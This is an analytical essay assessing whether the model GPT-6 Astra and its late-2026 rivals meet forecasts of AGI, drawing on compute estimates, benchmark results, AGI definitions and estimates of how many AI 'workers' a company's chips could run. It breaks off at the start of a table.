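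Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Its figures vary slightly between editions, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

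So Newport's essay came out in the middle of the faster period, and the next 13 months brought more than two-thirds as many points as the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gain again reached users over several releases. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162, so Astra added only four points.

The index is weaker evidence on whether newer models are more useful to companies, another point Newport raised. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than the 2024 ones, despite better benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning trains models on the same kind of task, so some of the gains on the index may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

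### How OpenAI trained Astra

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest training run so far. OpenAI also said that, for the first time, other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, the generation after the H100. The Next Web (2026) points out that he sold OpenAI those chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the site.

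In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture, and didn't say whether it was newly pretrained when the interviewer asked. He did say much of the compute went into safety and alignment. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed.

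There seems to be no independent estimate of Astra's training compute, but the hardware allows a rough one. Infobae reports a run of 90 to 120 days and an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion, though that cost is just the number of chips multiplied by the hours and a rental price. Transformer cites an estimate that an H100 is about three times as good as the A100s that trained GPT-4, and a Grace Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the same numerical precision, according to Nvidia's specifications. Four times as many chips as GPT-4 used, each about 7.5 times as fast as an A100 and running for slightly longer, gives about 33 times GPT-4's compute.

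That figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because OpenAI may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic or left chips idle for part of the run. If it is roughly right, Astra used about three times as much compute as GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted, and fell short of the hundredfold increase once expected of a model named GPT-5.

### How much did better algorithms add?

Effective compute also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ widely. *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's*, a Tom's Hardware article on an Epoch AI study of prices, gives one of the highest. The table compares it with the others.

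| Source | What became cheaper | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Training a model to a given level | 3 times a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Training a model to a given level | 1.8 to 5.6 times a year |
| Epoch AI | Pretraining, once reasoning techniques arrived | About 10 times, once |
| Tom's Hardware | Answering a hard science question at a fixed accuracy | 13 times a year |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. Better algorithms lower the price of an answer, but so do cheaper chips, thinner profit margins, and training a small model to imitate a large one. The 13-fold figure also comes from a single multiple-choice test, and developers may have cut the price of answering such questions more than the price of other work.

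The amount of compute a single improvement saves can depend on scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should train smaller models on more text. By the re-estimated formula, following their rule could have halved the compute needed to match Gopher, the oversized model they compared theirs with. At GPT-4's scale, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about five for a developer who had kept to the older rule. So an estimate of the savings from small experiments can be much lower than one from the largest models, even when both are correct.

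It is also unclear what to count as training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. Leaving that compute out makes the small model's algorithms look better than they are.

These choices determine whether Astra counts as a GPT-6 under the old convention, which required 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year for the three and a half years after GPT-4, they contributed a factor of about 47. Multiplying that by 33 makes Astra's effective compute about 1,500 times GPT-4's, well short of the threshold. If the tenfold saving from reasoning techniques is additional, the total is about 15,000, slightly past it.

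### Which scaling forecast was right?

The forecast that more pretraining alone would reach top-human performance did badly, although it was never fully tested. GPT-4.5 used only ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and no developer is known to have used 100 times as much. Such a model might have been impressive, but companies with every incentive to find out chose to use their chips in other ways, which suggests that they expected less from it than from the alternatives.

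The record supports the broader forecast that more compute, together with new training methods, would keep producing large gains. Aschenbrenner made this kind of forecast, counting better algorithms and longer thinking as well as compute. But larger final training runs explain little of the progress up to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some of the extra compute went into experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain.

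Evidence from Anthropic is similar. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's 11-week examination of the company's AI research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to help from AI. The finding depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. METR's finding also concerns only the speedup, so training compute growing at its old rate could still account for much of the progress.

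### What limits further scaling

Developers can't get much more compute by running the same chips for longer. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that chips and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year, but a run largely keeps the ones it started with. If a run must finish on a certain date and lasts t years, its effective compute is proportional to t × 4.5^(−t). This is highest when t is 1/ln 4.5, or about eight months. A developer who started earlier than that would finish with a worse model than one who waited for better chips and algorithms. If the stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, the best length is five months. Astra's run reportedly took three to four months, so a longer one would have gained little.

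A shortage of text probably won't stop the next increase either. Huang says that 400,000 GPUs are coming online next. A training run that used all of them for as long as Astra's run lasted would use about 130 times GPT-4's compute and would be the first full generation in the old sense. Even if all of that compute went into pretraining, the ideal amount of text would be about 80 trillion tokens, which developers could reach by repeating the roughly 30 trillion in Common Crawl a few times. Good problems for reinforcement learning may be scarcer, because somebody has to build each practice environment and its checker. Epoch AI lists shortages of both kinds of data among the obstacles that could keep training compute from growing as it expects.

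Chips are a tighter limit, because OpenAI also needs them to serve paying customers and run research experiments. Transformer cites estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and used 44 percent of its compute to answer users. A run with 100 times GPT-4's pretraining compute would have needed more chips than OpenAI had.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. It attributes this growth partly to an existing chip industry that could switch from making video-game hardware, and expects some of the advantages behind this growth to run out.

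Epoch AI also expects slower growth, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on its chip estimates. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but peak arithmetic speed, which matters more for pretraining, grew only 2.6-fold. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity per GPU for running agents, but the next generation will only about double the GB300's capacity.

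Electricity limits the larger steps. Infobae calculates that 400,000 GPUs would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, which is slightly more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. A GPT-6 in the old sense, with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would need about 300 times Astra's hardware if the chips and training time stayed the same. That hardware would draw around 90 gigawatts, close to a fifth of average electricity use in the United States.

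## Does GPT-6 match top people at most tasks?

GPT-6 Astra does not match top people at most tasks, as far as published tests can show. It beats almost any specialist at hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and it solves unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the typical person. But even models newer than Astra fail a large share of multi-step office assignments, and earlier models rarely produced research as good as the work in leading journals.

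The original Astra is no longer the strongest model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their flagships Claude Fable 5.2, the newest Gemini 4 models and GPT-6.2 Astra within ten days of each other. Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above the original Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A fair test of the forecast should include these newer models.

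Companies measure most of the scores themselves, and small differences mean little. On Terminal-Bench Science, where a model carries out scientific research tasks on a computer, OpenAI reports 64.6 percent for Astra, while *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* in the Hindustan Times reports 68.1 percent for the same model. In *AI #196*, Zvi writes that some common benchmarks have severe issues and that Epoch AI has begun reviewing benchmarks.

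### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Mathematicians wrote its problems to be about as difficult as research, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent.

OpenAI's table has no human score. Given enough time, a specialist could presumably solve some of the problems in their own field, but few mathematicians would get far with the rest. Astra reaches the level the forecasters had in mind on this kind of task, and probably passes it.

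Solving set problems is only part of mathematics, though. Second Thoughts' August 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* complained that models mostly solved FrontierMath problems "the wrong way", either by recalling an obscure theorem or by working through a long answer. Unlike a good proof, a brute-force answer may not teach mathematicians anything they can use on the next problem.

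Models have since helped solve open problems, which recall alone can't explain. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Zvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The worry about insight still has some force, because the Riemann proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code, far more than anyone could read. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

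### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, designed the games to need no knowledge of language or culture, so that a model couldn't pass by knowing a lot.

ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. For each level, the human baseline was the median number of moves among the players who finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra therefore did better than a typical player, but these results don't show how it compares with people who are unusually good at puzzles.

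ARC Prize published two main scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, using the same model with different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry information from one turn to the next only by writing it in its notes. If it works out that a switch rotates part of the board and doesn't write that down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between turns and condenses the history when the conversation gets long.

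Memory seems to matter more here than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with extra reasoning switched off, compared with 35.2 percent in the Standard harness at the same setting and 62.7 percent there with the maximum amount. The better memory also made the runs faster and cheaper, because Astra could reuse earlier work.

The 99.9 percent score is the fairer measure of whether Astra can do what people do, because the human players were allowed to remember the previous turn and a business that uses Astra can use the memory features too. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness shows that it is still poor at choosing what to write down on its own.

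ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after they could solve the games, and it admits it was wrong. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most jobs. Astra's 99.9 percent run was also expensive, at $18,817, which would pay human testers for about a thousand finished games.

### Office work

The table gives scores on office, software and academic tasks. The original Astra's scores come from OpenAI's launch table, except the FrontierSWE score, which Hindustan Times reports. The later results come from TecAdmin, Hindustan Times and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which all use the companies' own figures.

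| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Finish tasks by operating a computer | 72.6% | 89.3% (Fable 5.2, on the newer OSWorld 2.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% | 5.2 points above Astra (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| AutomationBench | Automate a business workflow | 41.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
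| FrontierSWE v2 | Carry out software engineering work | 65.5% | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 57.2% | 74.2% (Fable 5.2) |

None of these figures comes with a score for human professionals, so they don't show how the models compare with professionals. A model that completes 54 percent of the workflows on AutomationBench could be better than nearly all office workers if the workflows are very hard, or worse than a trainee if they are routine. Some of the scores also include partial credit. On OSWorld, a model earns points for a half-finished task, so Astra may have completed fewer than 72.6 percent of the tasks.

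Progress is very fast on some of these tests. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent, Astra scored 41.4 percent, and about two months later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent. Astra also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol.

On other tests, Astra hardly improved on Sol. It went from 59.9 to 60.3 percent on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, and from 47.4 to 50.0 percent on OpenAI's internal design tasks. In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scores 61.2 points on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at the time, only 0.3 more than Sol and behind three Anthropic models. Astra's large lead over other models in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 barely shows in the index.

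Two tests do compare AI with professionals. The first is OpenAI's GDPval. OpenAI also built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the original Astra, but the increase alone doesn't show how close either model is to a good consultant.

The Remote Labor Index is more informative. It consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, and photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. When the index first came out, the best AI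 agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models all did better than every earlier one, with Claude Fable 5 first. Better harnesses may account for part of the gain, and all three models are older than Astra.

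The index probably understates how well models would do at a typical desk job. Many of its projects are visual, and language models are trained much more on text. Work that is almost as good as the professional's also counts as a complete failure, though clients judge work in roughly the same way.

Harvey LAB-AA is a strict test of legal work. A model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and write something that meets every requirement of the brief. One material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the assignment's score to zero. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. If so, Fable 5.2, the top model on the Intelligence Index, failed more than half of the assignments.

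### Long tasks

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and k is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. The horizon is measured in the skilled person's time, and the model may take much less time than that.

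In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can't estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time unless the model fails enough tasks, and the best models now pass most of them. So the lack of a higher figure since then doesn't mean progress has stopped.

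A 50 percent chance of success is much too low for most paid work, and the horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the reluctance to call Astra AGI, says the horizon falls from 12 hours at 50 percent reliability to 70 minutes at 80 percent. Huxiu attributes these numbers to GPT-6, but METR doesn't seem to have published a horizon for Astra, and 12 hours is about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

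The two numbers give a k of about 0.6, whichever model they describe. The same curve implies a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90 percent reliability and about 19 seconds at 99 percent. The 19-second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, so I wouldn't take it literally. But it suggests why a model that can sometimes do a day and a half of an engineer's work still needs somebody to check it.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. A model that succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks might solve the same half every time, in which case a manager could learn which ones to hand over. Or it might fail any of them at random, which would make it much harder to work with. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on AA-AnalystAgent, where a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, gives a little evidence about which is true. IBTimes UK reports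 that the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, that would require an accuracy of about 91 percent per attempt. Since they surely aren't, the true average is probably lower, and there must be some questions that the model always gets right.

Second Thoughts argues that longer tasks are harder when they require skills that shorter ones don't. A robot able to assemble 10 bookshelves could assemble 20, because the work is the same. But a month of software work, unlike a day's, also involves designing the whole system, noticing that an early decision was wrong and using what you learned in the first week. A model could therefore have a horizon of several weeks on repetitive work and only a few hours on work that needs these skills.

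Companies do have examples of much longer projects. Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times, the model coordinated over 1,000 copies for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen and disk drivers. This would be a large project for a team of skilled programmers. But Anthropic chose the example, and we can't infer from one success how often such projects would fail. The model also had many existing operating systems to imitate, and it is easy to check whether a new one boots.

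### Research

AI models can now do most of the technical work in a research project, but that doesn't mean they can produce research that experts accept. Two useful tests of this both used models older than Astra.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

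Two projects is a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had written their own papers on the same questions. But the judges also knew those questions better than almost anyone, and the agents didn't have to come up with a question themselves.

The second test is much larger but has weaker judges. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. The AI papers came from a University of Zurich project in which language models choose a question, collect data, analyse it and write up the results without human help.

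Li scored each paper's idea and execution separately. A language model condensed the abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. A Google model read the full paper and scored its execution from 1 to 5.

| | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
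| Average chance that the idea is exceptional | 16.5% | 47.1% |
| Execution, out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
| Checks on whether the result is robust, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Explanation of why the effect occurs, out of 5 | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| Use difference-in-differences as main method | 74% | 24% |

Difference-in-differences is a standard way to study a policy. A researcher compares the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a similar place that didn't. The method is good but suits only certain questions, so a system that relies on it for three-quarters of its papers will miss many interesting ones. This reliance may come partly from the Zurich project rather than the models, because the project's software searches for policy changes that suit the method.

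Only seven of the AI papers, or 0.8 percent, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. Most human papers wouldn't either, and only about a quarter would do so if their scores for ideas and execution are unrelated. The human papers had also passed review at selective journals, while the AI sample includes everything the Zurich project produced. Economists' unpublished drafts might be a fairer comparison.

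The study attributes 71 percent of the quality gap to ideas and 29 percent to execution. I wouldn't put much weight on this split, because it comes from expressing each gap relative to how much the papers vary and adding the two. The measurements are also shaky. The models used to judge the ideas were trained mostly on decisions in management research, and their estimates of how many AI papers were exceptional varied widely. No human economist scored any of the papers.

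Still, in both studies the AI systems could run the analysis but did worse on the parts that depend on a researcher's judgement. In Li's study, the AI papers were as careful as the human ones about routine checks but much weaker at explaining why an effect occurred. Top researchers are valuable largely because they choose good problems and know what a result means, so a model without these skills would be more useful as an assistant than as a colleague.

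### What the models still lack

Unlike people, language models mostly don't get better at a job as they do it, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Second Thoughts says, "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." A new accountant is also slow and confused in her first hour, but within a year she has learned details such as which client always sends the wrong form.

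Developers partly get around this with notes. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes through a long programming job and search its earlier work, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary that may leave out why a repair failed. That should help within a single project, but it is less clear that notes can replace experience, since reading a very good manual on tax law doesn't make someone a tax lawyer. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for tracking each game, but Huxiu points out that it didn't keep the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in other tasks.

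Models also tend to need much more practice than people. Second Thoughts compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving in snow. It also doubts that models could learn a truly new idea from a few examples in a prompt, because they did badly on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding a rule from a handful of examples. The puzzle results are out of date, since Astra scores 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor to ARC-AGI-3. Models can now pick up a new rule quickly, but they have more trouble retaining what they learn.

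Models can also lack common sense about business. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. The system fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss is weak evidence, since many human shopkeepers lose money too, but a model that can explain commercial leases in detail should know that rent is due.

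Writing is a surprising weakness for systems trained mostly on text. Zvi says that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it". He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to continue. She found that they wrote better when asked to predict what came next than when asked to write, because asking them to write brought out all their usual mannerisms. This suggests that the problem is at least partly habit rather than a lack of ability. She thought Astra was the clear winner among the models she tried, but it would be an exaggeration to say that it matches a top novelist.

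AI is getting better at physical work but is still much worse at it than at office work. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and the original Astra 29.8, according to Hindustan Times. Specialised systems already do some real jobs. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That is still one mistake in every 25 parts on a single factory task, whereas a plumber has to do hundreds of different tasks in houses that weren't designed for robots.

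How much physical tasks matter depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks, but the work that OpenAI's Charter refers to could well include nursing, building and farming.

### Which definitions of AGI does Astra meet?

The table applies the main definitions to Astra and the newer models. Several of the answers are judgements, because nobody has run the tests those definitions call for.

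| Definition | What it requires | Do the models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast after GPT-4 | Top-human performance at most tasks | No. They reach it in mathematics with checkable answers and perhaps in some programming |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown. The best models fail nearly half of AutomationBench |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Possibly, for work with text and code. The Remote Labor Index counts against it |
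| Morris and colleagues, "Exceptional" | Match the 99th percentile of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks people typically do, with no gaps that testers can find in months | No. Legg himself called such claims premature in September |
| Hassabis | Have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100 percent on ten cognitive abilities, including storing long-term memories | Almost certainly not, because of memory |
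| Aschenbrenner | Do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer | Not shown. Experts rejected the research in both of Kirgis and colleagues' cases |
| LEAP panel | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Only in one narrow kind of game |

The "Competent" row is the hardest to judge. A median lawyer, accountant or programmer is much less skilled than a top one, and Astra probably does many of the median professional's individual tasks at least as well. I think a reasonable person could call Astra AGI by this definition. But the forecast was about top people, and the models aren't close to that level at most tasks.

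### The argument over the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios reports that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves whether Astra qualifies. He expects that in a few years people will look back and place the arrival of AGI at about this time, perhaps with this model. He also stressed that Astra can operate a computer, often faster than a person, so it can do work itself where earlier models mostly gave advice.

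This is a more reasonable position than the headlines suggested. If machines gain abilities gradually, there may be no obvious day when AGI arrives, and a historian could sensibly date it to the first model that did a wide range of work on its own. But the historian would need to know what happened next. In 2030, Astra might look like the start of AGI, or like one of several models released in an unusually busy year.

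Brockman avoided saying that Astra meets any particular definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which used to include a clause about AGI. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that AGI was "sort of" here, according to Information Age.

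Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, but Business Standard notes that he had already said in March that he thought it effectively had. He may have been right both times by his own definition, but Astra can't be what convinced him if he already believed this in March.

By contrast, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but such gaps are evidence that Astra falls short of Legg's minimal AGI, not evidence against the forecast about most tasks.

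Walsh's criticism of the evidence is stronger. He says that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something meant to be general. He also thinks OpenAI has a financial reason to claim AGI, because it needs to keep raising money and is preparing to go public. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, and ARC Prize is about as independent a source as there is. It ran its own tests and called Astra's results a major milestone, but declined to call Astra AGI.

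Gary Marcus also rejects the claim. Given how high he sets the bar for AGI, no score on an office benchmark could satisfy him.

Huxiu also argues that if Astra had really crossed the line, the debate would have ended. I don't find this convincing, because people still argue about whether viruses are alive even though they agree on what viruses do. The article's better point is that three OpenAI executives gave different answers about AGI. One said it would come by the end of the year, another said the company was 80 percent of the way there, and a third called it a spiritual concept. If OpenAI had a definite test for AGI, they would presumably have given the same answer.

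OpenAI's Charter does define AGI in a way that others could test. Business Standard points out that the launch materials don't formally claim AGI. To support such a claim, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with working professionals across most occupations, and the little evidence of that kind doesn't yet favour the models.

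## How many capable workers would such a model add?

If a future model matched top specialists at most tasks, its effect on society would depend partly on how many copies the available computers could run. Researchers use the term "effective workforce" for the number of human workers whose output those copies could match. Published estimates for a single large AI company centre on 7 to 20 million workers, but less generous assumptions give fewer than 100,000.

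### From tokens to researchers

Tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, are a convenient unit for measuring a model's work because the computing required depends largely on how many tokens the model processes. In English, 100 tokens are about 75 words.

In the supplement to their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues divide the tokens one company can generate in a day by the tokens a model uses on a day's worth of research:

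10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

OpenAI's computers for running models can produce roughly 10¹³, or ten trillion, tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Counting 500,000 tokens as one researcher's daily work gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues think the tokens per researcher-day could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 to 200 million.

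The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers in October 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated daily tokens in two ways. First, OpenAI's hardware for running models was equivalent to about 480,000 H100 chips, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, that makes 20 trillion tokens. The two methods agree fairly well, so the token estimate is the more reliable half of the calculation.

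It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, OpenAI would have 2.4 to 24 million workers. Some earlier studies instead divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. With a common guess for the brain's computing power, OpenAI would have had only about 100,000 workers.

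UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018, and there are presumably more than 10 million now. According to Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people*, UNESCO's figures come from national surveys and cover basic research, applied research and experimental development. Adding 2 million researchers would increase the world's research workforce by about a fifth, and adding 20 million would roughly triple it. The effect on AI research alone would be far larger, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers.

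### How reliable are the inputs?

The 500,000-token figure is the weakest input. It comes from 2024 models on one benchmark, and newer models think for longer and use more tokens. It is also an average of how many tokens the models wrote, whether or not the result was as good as a researcher's day of work.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal website 01.me, assumed that each worker produces 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month. That is 100 tokens a second throughout working hours, or 2.9 million a day, nearly six times Chan and colleagues' figure. The site also assumed that cloud services keep half their capacity free for busy periods. It estimated that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, about a third of the number Chan and colleagues give for one company.

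The figure of ten trillion tokens could be too low or too high. It is below Epoch AI's median of 19 trillion for autumn 2025, and computing capacity has grown a great deal since. But Epoch AI based its figure on GPT-5, which it priced at $10 per million output tokens. If an expert-level model cost $50 per million because it needed five times as much computing per token, the same chips would produce a fifth as many tokens, and the number of researchers would fall from 20 million to 4 million.

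Epoch AI's figure of 20 trillion tokens is an estimate of what customers were already receiving, so OpenAI could put the whole workforce on research only by switching off ChatGPT. A company might do that if it expected the research to be worth more than the lost revenue, but it would be risking a lot of money.

Chan and colleagues also state that they assume expert-level systems that cost about as much to run as today's. Current models are not at expert level in every area. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did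 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeed at real work inside the company. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents can reliably handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He may underestimate how fast the success rates are rising, but his point is a good reason not to count today's agents as researchers.

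The table repeats the calculation on the less favourable assumptions that OpenAI uses a tenth of its ten trillion tokens for research and that a researcher-day takes 5 million tokens, the top of Chan and colleagues' range. If only 35 percent of attempts succeed and failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, each useful researcher-day takes about 14 million tokens.

| Inputs | Tokens a day | Tokens per researcher-day | Workers |
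|---|---|---|---|
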